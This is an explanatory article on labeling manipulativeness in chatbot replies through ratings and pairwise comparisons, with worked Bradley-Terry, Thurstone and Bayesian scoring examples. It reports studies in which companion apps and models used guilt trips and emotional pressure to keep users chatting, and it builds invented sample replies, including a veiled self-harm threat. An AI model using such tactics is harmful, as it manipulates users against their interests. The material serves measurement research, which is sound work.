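# Pairwise and Absolute Judgments for Labeling Psychological Constructs in AI Data

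## What is labeled, and the ways to ask for a label

Pairwise and absolute judgments are two ways of labeling text. In an absolute rating, a person, called an annotator, reads one text on its own and gives it a yes or no, a point on a scale or a position on a slider. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator reads two texts and picks the one that shows more of some quality. Psychologists have worked with paired comparisons since the 1920s. AI researchers now apply both methods to chatbot conversations, sometimes using a language model (a model judge) instead of a human annotator.

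The choice between the methods matters most for qualities that people have to infer because they can't observe them directly, such as manipulativeness or emotional pressure. Psychologists call these qualities constructs. Unlike a word count, a judgment of whether a chatbot's reply is manipulative depends on the reader, the reader's definition of manipulative and the wording of the question.

### What the labels are for

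Some researchers want labels to train a classifier. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had seven people judge 553 simulated conversations and trained small detection models on the answers. A detector has to output yes or no, so the researchers converted the seven-point ratings, counting an average of 4 (the midpoint) or higher as a yes.

Others want to test a model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a model to mark whether each of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, was present in replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers prompted Gemini to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Researchers also use labels to count incidents in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues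 (2026) applied an automated severity rating to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The most common of the severe problems they looked for was a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

These percentages all depend on a cut-off, the intensity above which an item (one reply or one conversation) counts as showing the construct. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is more manipulative than the old one doesn't need a cut-off, which makes comparisons an attractive option.

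### Why the constructs are fuzzy

Most philosophical accounts describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions for AI systems by four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It found no consensus definition. Annotators can't see in a transcript how a developer trained the system, which is where incentives come from, so they mostly disagree about the other three.

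Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. An annotator who applied that definition strictly would not label an open guilt trip as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Akbulut and colleagues count any appeal to guilt as a cue, whether or not it is hidden. When the influence is hidden, asking the target is a poor way to detect it. In the experiments of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the agent and the topic, rated a manipulative agent as helpful.

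Intent is even harder to label. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions based on the manipulator's intentions work well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing messages, but badly when the chatbot itself is influencing people. Carroll and colleagues propose attributing intent to a system when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. That may work for someone with access to the model's internals, but someone who reads a single reply has to guess whether the system reasoned or planned in this way.

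The legal and philosophical definitions of manipulation treat harm differently. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms the person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it changes what the person believes or does. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) avoids the dispute by having annotators judge whether something is manipulation and then, separately, whether it is wrong.

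Some philosophers doubt that a boundary exists between manipulation and other influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, none of which is necessary. Influences then lie on a continuum with no clear dividing line. If Cohen is right, a yes-or-no question forces annotators to draw their own line, and they will draw it in different places.

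Comparisons avoid disagreement about where to draw the line. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) used them to label the relatedness of sentences, which also has no agreed definition. Annotators read a short description and some examples, then made only relative judgments. But two annotators who weigh secrecy and pressure differently will still rank the same replies differently.

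### Five replies to one goodbye

An invented example will serve from here on. A user of a companion chatbot writes "I should go to bed" and gets one of five replies:

- A: "Good night"
- B: "Already? We were having fun"
- C: "I'll be lonely without you"
- D: "After all I've done, you just leave?"
- E: "If you go, I don't know what I'll do"

Real companion apps send replies like these. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps and sorted the responses into six tactics. They found at least one tactic in 37.4% of the responses from five of the apps, and in none from the sixth, a wellness app. Reply B resembles their "premature exit" category, and reply C resembles "emotional neglect", in which the chatbot implies that leaving will hurt it. Their category "emotional pressure to respond" covers only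 questions that press the user for an answer, while the example uses "emotional pressure" in its wider everyday sense.

Nearly all readers would rank A last, but the order of the others is debatable. B could be friendliness. C is a statement of feeling and D is an accusation, and it isn't obvious which is harder on a tired user. E may be a veiled threat of self-harm or just a clumsy way of saying the evening will be dull.

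### The formats

The table shows what an annotator would see in each format, with one possible answer.

| Format | What the annotator sees | One answer, and what it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Reply C. "Does this reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay?" Yes / No | "Yes": C lies above this annotator's cut-off, by an unknown margin |
| Likert rating | Reply C. "This reply puts emotional pressure on the user to stay." 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | "5": C belongs on the fifth of seven ordered steps |
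| Slider | Reply C. "How much emotional pressure does this reply put on the user to stay?" 0 (none) to 100 (extreme) | "62": a position on this annotator's own scale |
| Pairwise comparison, no ties | Replies C and D. "Which reply puts more emotional pressure on the user to stay?" C / D | "D": D ranks above C, by an unknown margin |
| Pairwise comparison with ties | The same question. C / D / About the same | "About the same": any gap is too small for this annotator to call |
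| Graded comparison | The same question. C much more / C slightly more / D slightly more / D much more | "D much more": the order, and roughly how wide the gap is |
| Full ranking | All five replies. "Put these replies in order, from most emotional pressure to least." | "E, D, C, B, A": the order of all ten pairs |
| Best-worst scaling | Replies B, C, D and E. "Which reply puts the most emotional pressure on the user to stay? Which puts the least?" | "E most, B least": the order of five of the six pairs |

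Absolute ratings place a reply on a scale, but annotators can interpret the same scale differently. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one reviewer who awards five stars to anything not bad and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. It also notes that the steps of a Likert scale may be unequal, so the distance from "slightly" to "moderately" need not match the distance from "moderately" to "strongly". Likert items that ask for agreement have another problem. Contro and colleagues showed their annotators the statement "The AI agent was being manipulative (General)". An annotator can strongly agree with this whether the manipulation is mild or severe, so the answer mixes how manipulative the agent was with how sure the annotator is.

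A slider removes the coarse steps, but its starting position can bias answers toward that position. A visual analog scale avoids this by having the annotator click on a blank line.

In pairwise comparison without ties, an annotator who sees no difference between C and D has to guess, and the recorded guess looks the same as a considered answer. Allowing ties fixes that but introduces a new ambiguity, since "about the same" can mean that the two replies are equal or that the annotator can't decide. Graded comparison recovers some information about how far apart the replies are, but annotators again use their own standards for "much more".

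A full ranking gives the most information from one answer, and it also imposes consistency. Separate pairwise answers can be intransitive, meaning that they form a circle, such as C above D, D above E and E above C. A ranking can't record such a circle, so it would hide any in the annotator's judgments. Ranking also becomes laborious as the list grows, since a ranking of five replies has to order 10 pairs and a ranking of a thousand has to order 499,500.

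Best-worst scaling is a compromise in which the annotator picks only the replies that show the most and the least of the construct. If the annotator picks E as most and B as least from B, C, D and E, then E ranks above the other three, and C and D rank above B. This settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of C and D unknown. Turning many such answers into one score per reply requires a scoring rule or a statistical model, such as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one reply ranks above another depends only on the difference between their scores.

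The comparative answers don't show whether any of the replies is a problem, because an annotator who finds all four harmless and one who finds all four alarming can both answer "E most, B least".

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely the scores would match if someone repeated the labeling. Validity is how well the scores measure the construct they are named after. Good reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, the five replies contain two, five, five, seven and nine words, so a judge that only counted words would put A lowest, then B and C together, then D, then E. It would produce the same ranking every time, and the ranking would look quite sensible, but it would measure only length.

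Validity also depends on which effect the labels are meant to track, so researchers have to choose that effect before they can check the labels against it. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. A reply that hinted at "one more thing" kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 63 for a reply in which the bot grabs the user by the arm and 16 for a neutral farewell. Among those who went on talking, about 4% reacted negatively to the hint and 33% to the grab. The grab would probably rank highest on labels of perceived pressure, but the hint should rank highest on labels meant to predict who stays. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behavior.

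### Measuring agreement

Agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same labels to the same items. It is easier to measure than validity, and most studies report it. The raw percentage of matching labels overstates how reliable the annotators are, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators.

Say that annotator 1 answers the yes-or-no question with a yes for C, D and E, and annotator 2 with a yes for D and E only. They agree on four replies out of five, or 0.80. Annotator 1 says yes 60% of the time and annotator 2 40%. Two people answering at random at those rates would both say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and both say no with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so chance agreement is 0.48. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement on chance:

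kappa = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more labels per item, which may come from different people for different items. It measures the share of label pairs that agree within each item and estimates chance agreement from how often each label was used across all items.

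Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed when some labels are missing, and it can treat a 2 and a 7 as a larger disagreement than a 6 and a 7, which makes it popular for Likert ratings.

Both kappa and alpha can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two annotators label 100 replies. They both call 90 manipulative and 2 harmless, and split on the other 8, four each way. They agree on 92%, but each labels 94% of the replies manipulative, so chance agreement is already about 89% and kappa is only 0.29. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is twice the average share of one label times the average share of the other, which is 11% here, so AC1 is 0.91. Contro and colleagues, most of whose conversations came from prompts that asked for manipulation,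 report both alpha and AC1 for this reason, and got 0.61 and 0.80 on the same labels. Neither number is the true level of agreement, because each rests on different assumptions about how annotators guess.

For rankings, the usual statistic is Kendall's W. It adds up the ranks each item received and measures the spread of these totals as a share of the widest spread possible. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when every item has the same total. If three annotators rank the five replies identically except that one swaps C and D, the totals are 3, 6, 10, 11 and 15, and W is 0.96.

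Split-half correlation measures the reliability of the final scores, whereas the other statistics measure agreement between people. Abdalla and colleagues divided the answers to each best-worst question into two halves, scored every item separately from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation over 1,000 repetitions was 0.84. Collecting more answers per item raises this figure even if annotators agree no more than before. Including items that are far apart, such as "Good night" and a veiled threat, also raises it because such items are easy to rank consistently.

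For these reasons, a number from one format can't be compared with a number from another as if both measured the same thing. If one annotator rates replies A to E as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher annotator rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, they never give the same reply the same rating, and Cohen's kappa is −0.14. But they put the replies in the same order, so W is 1 and they would agree on every pairwise comparison. A study that reported kappa for its ratings and W for its rankings would seem to have found a large advantage for ranking, but the gap would come only from how the two statistics treat a difference in strictness. A fair test has to evaluate both formats the same way, for instance by converting the ratings into the order they imply, or by checking both sets of scores against an outside measure.

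## How comparisons and ratings become scores

Researchers use a measurement model to turn answers, such as a "D" from a comparison or a "5" from a rating, into one score per reply. In this model, each reply has a latent score that represents its intensity on the construct, and the scores determine the probability of every possible answer. Researchers then look for the scores that make the answers they collected most probable.

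### Thurstone's noisy impressions

The oldest of these models starts from the observation that people who judge the same pair of items twice don't always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded from this, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), that the impression an item makes on an observer varies. An annotator may find reply C a little more pressing today than yesterday. In Thurstone's model, the impressions scatter around a typical value, which serves as the item's score. Ambiguous items have a wider scatter, so the impressions of reply E, which could be a veiled threat or a clumsy remark, would probably vary more than those of "Good night".

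To compare D with C, the annotator forms one impression of each and picks the larger:

impression of D = z_D + noise

impression of C = z_C + noise

Here z_D and z_C are the scores. If they are equal, the noise alone decides and each reply wins half the time. As the gap widens, the noise reverses the order less often, so the proportion of wins reveals the size of the gap. Thurstone used normally distributed impressions, which gives

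z_D − z_C = x × √(s_D² + s_C² − 2 × r × s_D × s_C)

The two s terms are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between their noise. x is the proportion of wins converted into standard deviations, which gives 0 for 50%, 0.43 for 67% and 0.84 for 80%.

If every pair had its own correlation, each new observation would add a new unknown and the equations would be unsolvable. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all items have the same scatter and that the noise is uncorrelated. With the scatter as the unit of measurement, the equation simplifies to z_D − z_C = 1.414x. If D beats C in 10 of 15 comparisons, x is 0.43 and the gap is 1.414 × 0.43 = 0.61.

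The assumption of no correlation is debatable. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens of handwriting, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast lowers the correlation, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero for items as complex as handwriting. Chatbot replies are also complex, but contrast may well affect them too, making "I'll be lonely without you" seem gentler next to "After all I've done, you just leave?" than it does alone.

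### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, his own interest came from taste tests, where people judge more easily when they have only a few samples in front of them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same model for chess players in the 1920s. It gives the probability that item i beats item j as

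P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_i − z_j)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.69 gives 67%, 1.39 gives 80% and 3 gives 95%. The arithmetic is often easier with strengths, where an item's strength is exp(z):

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

In this form, the odds that D beats C are D's strength divided by C's. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If D beats C at odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B at 2 to 1, then D must beat B at 4 to 1. Conversely, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that assuming each item has a single strength and that odds multiply in this way leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

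Bradley-Terry also fits Thurstone's picture of noisy impressions, but with a different noise distribution. Hamilton and colleagues recount a derivation in which each impression comes from many small stimuli. If the observer averages them, the impression is normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, whereas if only the strongest stimulus counts, the result is Bradley-Terry. An annotator who judges a reply by its overall tone would then match Thurstone's model, and one who reacts to the single most manipulative phrase would match Bradley-Terry. The derivation is appealing but a poor reason to choose a model, because the two usually give nearly the same results in practice.

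### Three replies, 45 comparisons

Suppose annotators compare replies B, C and D in pairs, judging each pair 15 times. D beats C 10–5, C beats B 10–5 and D beats B 12–3. D has 22 wins in all, C has 15 and B has 8.

For any candidate scores, the likelihood is the probability of getting exactly these answers. If the judgments are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the 45 answers. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

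log-likelihood = 10 ln P(D beats C) + 5 ln P(C beats D) + 10 ln P(C beats B) + 5 ln P(B beats C) + 12 ln P(D beats B) + 3 ln P(B beats D)

If all three scores were equal, every probability would be 0.5 and the log-likelihood would be −31.2. The best scores raise it to −26.6, which makes the observed answers about 100 times as probable.

Zermelo's method for finding the best scores needs only a few lines of code. It starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

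new strength of i = wins of i / sum over opponents j of (comparisons between i and j / (strength of i + strength of j))

The denominator is where the method allows for the quality of the opposition. If all strengths start at 1, every denominator is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15, and the first round gives 22/15, 15/15 and 8/15. As a ratio, that is 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. The second round gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 and the third 3.76 : 2.03 : 1. The strengths settle at 4 : 2 : 1, where another round changes nothing:

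- D: 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) = 4
- C: 15 / (15/6 + 15/3) = 2
- B: 8 / (15/5 + 15/3) = 1

The latent scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths, so D scores 1.39, C scores 0.69 and B scores 0. The predictions match the counts:

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| D against C | 10 of 15 | 15 × 4/6 = 10 |
| C against B | 10 of 15 | 15 × 2/3 = 10 |
| D against B | 12 of 15 | 15 × 4/5 = 12 |

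*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that Zermelo's method raises the likelihood at every step and reaches the same best-fitting scores from any starting point, if the comparisons link the items well enough. The method can be slow on large datasets. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) presents a rearranged update rule that gives identical scores much faster. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, the new rule needed 12 rounds instead of about 1,270.

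The match in the table is perfect only because the invented counts follow the rule that odds multiply. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the best fit guarantees that each item's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. If D had beaten B only 10–5, the totals would be 20 for D, 15 for C and 10 for B. The best-fitting model would then predict 9.2 wins for D over C, 9.2 for C over B and 10.8 for D over B. D's total is still 20, but the predictions for all three pairs are wrong. Comparing observed and predicted counts pair by pair is therefore a basic test of the model.

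Bradley applies this test to a taste experiment with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicted about 116. The discrepancies over all pairs gave a chi-square of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, about what chance would produce. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it doesn't, one or more of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack. Among the five goodbyes, E would be the most likely to cause a poor fit, because only E hints at self-harm.

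Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same result for the 45 comparisons. Estimated separately for each pair, the gaps are 0.61 between D and C, 0.61 between C and B, and 1.19 between D and B. The two smaller gaps add up to 1.22, which would predict 12.1 wins for D over B instead of 12, a difference too small to detect with 15 comparisons.

A simpler approach is to score each reply by its share of wins: 73% for D, 50% for C and 27% for B. That gives the right order here because every reply faced the same opponents equally often. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that when annotators see only some of the pairs, a reply's share of wins depends on which opponents it faced. If B met only "Good night" and won 90% of the time, while C met only D and won 33%, B would look far more intense than C.

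### Ties, rankings and best-worst choices

The basic model has no place for "about the same". Davidson's 1970 extension adds one parameter, θ, for how readily annotators declare ties. In the form that Hunter gives, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

i wins : j wins : tie = strength of i : strength of j : θ × √(strength of i × strength of j)

With θ = 1, the ratio for D and C is 4 : 2 : 2.83, so D wins 45% of the time, C wins 23% and they tie 32%. When they don't tie, D still beats C two to one. Ties become rarer as the gap grows: for D and B the ratio is 4 : 1 : 2, and ties fall to 29%.

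As a shortcut, many researchers count a tie as half a win for each item, which can shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose D wins 8 of 15 comparisons, C wins 2 and 5 are ties. With half wins the result is 10.5–4.5, a score gap of 0.85. Davidson's model, fitted to the same 15 answers, gives a gap of 1.39, because D won four to one among annotators who saw a difference. With half wins, annotators who agree that two replies are close produce the same score as annotators who split evenly over which is worse.

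Hunter also describes an older model by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge estimates the gap with some error and declares a tie when the estimate falls below a threshold. That is closer to what an annotator probably does when a gap is too small to judge. Agresti (1992) extends the comparison model to graded answers such as "D much more".

The Plackett-Luce model handles full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the most intense item, then the most intense of those that remain, and so on. At each step an item's chance is its share of the remaining strength. For the order D, C, B the probability is

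4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.38

The probabilities of the three orders that put D above C (D-C-B, D-B-C and B-D-C) add up to 0.67, the same probability Bradley-Terry gives for that pair. A researcher can therefore combine rankings and pairwise comparisons of the same items in one analysis.

Plackett-Luce makes the strong assumption that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on the list, which is implausible for near-duplicates. Suppose the list contains D, C and a paraphrase of C, "I'll feel lonely without you", with the same strength as C. The model predicts that annotators pick D as the most intense 4/8 = 50% of the time, down from 67% when D faces C alone. But an annotator who finds D harsher than C will also find it harsher than the paraphrase, so the true figure should stay near 67%. Sampling many replies from one chatbot is likely to produce such near-duplicates.

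For best-worst scaling, the usual score needs no fitting at all. Abdalla and colleagues computed it as

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

The result runs from −1 to 1, and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Each of their items appeared in about eight sets of four.

Suppose that one annotator, who always orders the replies E, D, C, B, A, answers all five possible sets of four. E appears in four sets and is "most" in every one, so it scores 1. D is "most" only in the set without E, so it scores 0.25. C scores 0, B scores −0.25 and A scores −1. The gap between E and D is three times the gap between D and C, although the annotator gave only an order. The uneven spacing comes entirely from how the sets overlap. With many annotators who sometimes disagree, the spacing becomes more informative, because they disagree mainly about the order of close replies.

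Best-worst counts have the same weakness as shares of wins, since a reply scores higher when it is compared with milder replies. A researcher can reduce the problem by placing each reply in varied sets, or by converting each answer into its five implied pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. But those five pairs come from only two choices, so treating them as five separate judgments makes the scores look more certain than they are.

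### Ratings and personal cut-offs

The counterpart of Bradley-Terry for Likert ratings is an ordered-response model. It also assumes that the annotator forms a noisy impression of an item, but the annotator compares that impression with a set of mental cut-offs instead of with a second item. A seven-point scale has six cut-offs. The annotator gives a 1 if the impression falls below the lowest cut-off, a 2 if it falls between the lowest and the next, and so on up to 7. Each annotator has their own cut-offs.

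Suppose two annotators perceive the same intensity in every reply: 0 in B, 0.69 in C and 1.39 in D. Annotator 1 reserves high ratings for extreme cases and has cut-offs at −0.5, 0.4, 1.1, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.2. Annotator 2 gives high ratings freely and has cut-offs at −1.9, −1.2, −0.5, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8. Annotator 1 rates C a 3 because it lies between their second and third cut-offs, while annotator 2 rates C a 5 because it lies between their fourth and fifth.

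| Reply | Intensity both perceive | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.69 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1.39 | 4 | 6 |

If both annotators rate every reply, the averages are 3, 4 and 5, and the replies are in the right order. But in most large projects, each annotator rates only part of the data. If annotator 1 rates D and annotator 2 rates C, then D gets a 4 and C gets a 5, so C scores higher even though it is milder. An average of raw ratings therefore reflects both the intensity of the reply and the rating habits of the annotators who rated it.

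The average rating for the same item also depends on who rates it. Contro and colleagues counted an average of 4 or higher as manipulative. By that rule, C counts as manipulative with one annotator of each type, but not with two like annotator 1. With two like annotator 2, its average is well above 4.

Adding noise to the impressions turns the cut-offs into probabilities:

P(annotator a rates item i at k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_ak − z_i)))

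Here t_ak is annotator a's cut-off between ratings k and k + 1. C has a score of 0.69, so annotator 1 gives it a 3 or lower 60% of the time, and annotator 2 only 23% of the time. Researchers estimate the scores and cut-offs together, so they can attribute a low rating partly to the annotator's strictness. This takes more data because each annotator adds six unknowns. To tell a strict annotator from a mild set of replies, researchers also need annotators to rate some of the same items, or items linked by other annotators' ratings.

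A common alternative is to subtract each annotator's average rating. In the table, this gives both annotators the same scores of −1, 0 and 1. It fails when annotators see different material. Someone who happened to rate only guilt trips would have a high average because of the material, and subtracting it would make the guilt trips look ordinary. Subtraction also doesn't correct for scale points of unequal width.

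Some analyses leave out the cut-offs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) models a rating as the item's score plus random noise. Under that assumption, averaging is sensible because the noise cancels out as ratings accumulate. Differences in annotators' personal strictness don't cancel out in the same way unless each item is rated by a large, fresh random sample of annotators.

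The formula for ratings has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, except that a cut-off replaces the second item's score. An absolute rating is therefore in effect a comparison between the reply and a standard that only the annotator knows. A yes-or-no question is the simplest case because it has only one cut-off.

Pairwise comparison removes that private standard. Suppose an annotator with a cut-off of 0 answers yes or no for C and D separately, and the chance of a yes is 0.80 for D and 0.67 for C. The chance that only D gets a yes is 0.80 × 0.33 = 0.27, and the chance that only C does is 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.13, a ratio of 2 to 1. A stricter annotator with a cut-off of 1.39 says yes to D half the time and to C a third of the time. The chances are then 0.33 and 0.17, so the ratio is still 2 to 1 and the annotator's strictness cancels out of the comparison. Hamilton and colleagues describe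 the same result for exam candidates, where the difficulty of the test cancels out once exactly one of two candidates has passed it.

### What the models assume

All of these models place items on a single line. Five replies form ten pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability, but Bradley-Terry derives all ten from the four gaps between adjacent scores. For 1,000 replies, it derives 499,500 probabilities from 999 gaps. This is why a modest number of comparisons can rank a large dataset. Placing items on a single line also rules out cycles. If D usually beats C and C usually beats B, then D's probability of beating B must be at least as high as either of those probabilities. If people's judgments do form a cycle, with B usually beating D, no set of scores can reproduce them.

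A single line also hides disagreement between groups of annotators. Thurstone first stated his law for one observer, then extended it to groups, provided that prejudices for or against particular elements don't split the group. If half the annotators care about secrecy and always pick C, and half care about pressure and always pick D, the replies tie at 50% and get equal scores, just as they would if every annotator found them indistinguishable.

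Bradley gives a small real example in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one comparison out of ten, and the second preferred it in seven out of ten. In the pooled data, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, and a test showed no sign of a difference between them (chi-square 1.07 on two degrees of freedom). A test of whether the judges disagreed gave a chi-square of 8.50, well beyond what chance usually produces. A researcher who suspects such a split can find it by fitting each group of judges separately.

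The likelihood also assumes that judgments are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. An annotator who compares C and D 15 times may remember the first answer and repeat it, producing a 15–0 score with only one judgment's worth of evidence. The ten pairs in a ranking of five replies aren't independent either. The basic model gives equal weight to every annotator's answers, but some models account for careless annotators.

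Finally, the comparisons have to connect all the items, directly or through other items, but they don't have to cover every pair. In Bradley's taste experiment, nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2. The fitted strengths were 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, so the model predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 62% of the time. If tasters had compared version 1 only with 2, and version 3 only with 4, the model could not have placed versions 1 and 2 on the same scale as versions 3 and 4.

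AI data can easily end up on separate scales, because the comparisons that developers use to train language models are typically between two responses to the same prompt (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). If annotators compare goodbyes only with goodbyes and investment advice only with investment advice, each group gets its own scale. Developers get around this by training a reward model, which computes a score for every response from the text of the prompt and the response. But the comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. That depends on how the reward model generalizes.

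A network can also fail when the results are too one-sided. If "Good night" loses every comparison, lowering its score always improves the likelihood, so the best score is minus infinity. The same happens when one group of items beats another group every time. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Otherwise the model needs a prior, an assumption about how far apart scores are likely to be.

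### Why the zero is arbitrary

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. With scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the gap between D and C is 0.69, and the model predicts that D beats C 67% of the time. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the gap nor the prediction. Likewise, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same predictions as strengths of 400, 200 and 100. The Thurstone, Davidson and Plackett-Luce models also have this property.

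Researchers therefore choose a zero by convention. They may set one item's score to 0, as the example does with B, or make all the scores add up to 0, which gives D 0.69, C 0 and B −0.69. Newman prefers the second convention because an item's strength is then its odds of beating an average item in the set. D's strength, for example, is 2. If the researcher then adds a hundred harsher replies, D's score falls even though the reply hasn't changed, because the score is measured from the average of the set.

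The unit isn't arbitrary in the way the zero is, because doubling every score would change the predictions. The unit depends on how noisy the judgments are. If more attentive annotators preferred D to C 12–3 instead of 10–5, the gap would double from 0.69 to 1.39, even though the replies were the same. Scores from two separate studies can therefore differ in both their zero and their unit.

The ordered-response model doesn't have a natural zero either, since adding 10 to every score and every cut-off leaves its predictions unchanged. But it places each reply relative to the annotators' cut-offs, which pairwise comparisons don't provide, so a researcher can report that C lies above the point where annotator 2 starts giving a 5.

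## Bayesian models for few labels and uneven annotators

A reply that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite Bradley-Terry score, however few comparisons there are. Suppose three annotators compare E with B and all pick E. If B's score is fixed at 0 and E's score is z, the probability of these three answers is s(z)³, where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This probability keeps rising toward 1 as z increases, so no finite z maximizes it.

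Extra labels make this rarer but don't rule it out. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe 150 school essays that examiners compared in random pairs, with each essay in about 13 comparisons. Eight essays still won all their comparisons or lost all of them. A project with three or four comparisons per reply will run into the problem often.

### Adding a prior

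A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which scores are plausible before anyone has compared anything. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes which scores are plausible afterward. A common prior is the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of scores between about −2 and 2. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of E's posterior is

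3 ln s(z) − z²/2

and it peaks where its slope is zero:

3(1 − s(z)) = z

The left side is the upward pull of the three wins, which weakens as z grows because a win becomes less surprising. The right side is the prior's pull back toward 0. The two sides are equal at z = 0.88, where s(z) is 0.707 and 3 × (1 − 0.707) = 0.88. This value is the posterior mode, which serves as E's score.

The sharpness of the peak gives the uncertainty. A normal distribution with the same curvature has

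standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + 3 s(z)(1 − s(z))) = 1 / √1.62 = 0.79

A 95% range for E's score therefore runs from −0.66 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range, E would lose to B about two times in three, and at the top it would win 92% of the time. The chance that E is really milder than B is roughly one in eight. This is enough evidence to send E for a second look, but the estimate is too imprecise to report how much more pressure E exerts than B.

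The score of 0.88 depends mostly on the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 doubles the score to 1.76. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead give every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an imaginary item. If that item's score is also 0, E has four wins in five comparisons and scores ln 4 = 1.39. Hamilton and Tawn test a version with a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss, which gives E a score of ln 13 = 2.56. All of these choices are defensible, so a researcher who reports a score based on three comparisons should also report the prior.

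A prior can also change the order of the replies. D beat B in 12 of 15 comparisons, and from those answers alone the standard normal prior gives D a score of 1.01, above E's 0.88. This caution is sensible when estimating each score, but it can cause problems when looking for the worst replies, because a severe reply with few comparisons can look milder than a moderate one with many. Sorting by the upper end of each reply's 95% range puts E (2.42) back above D (2.00).

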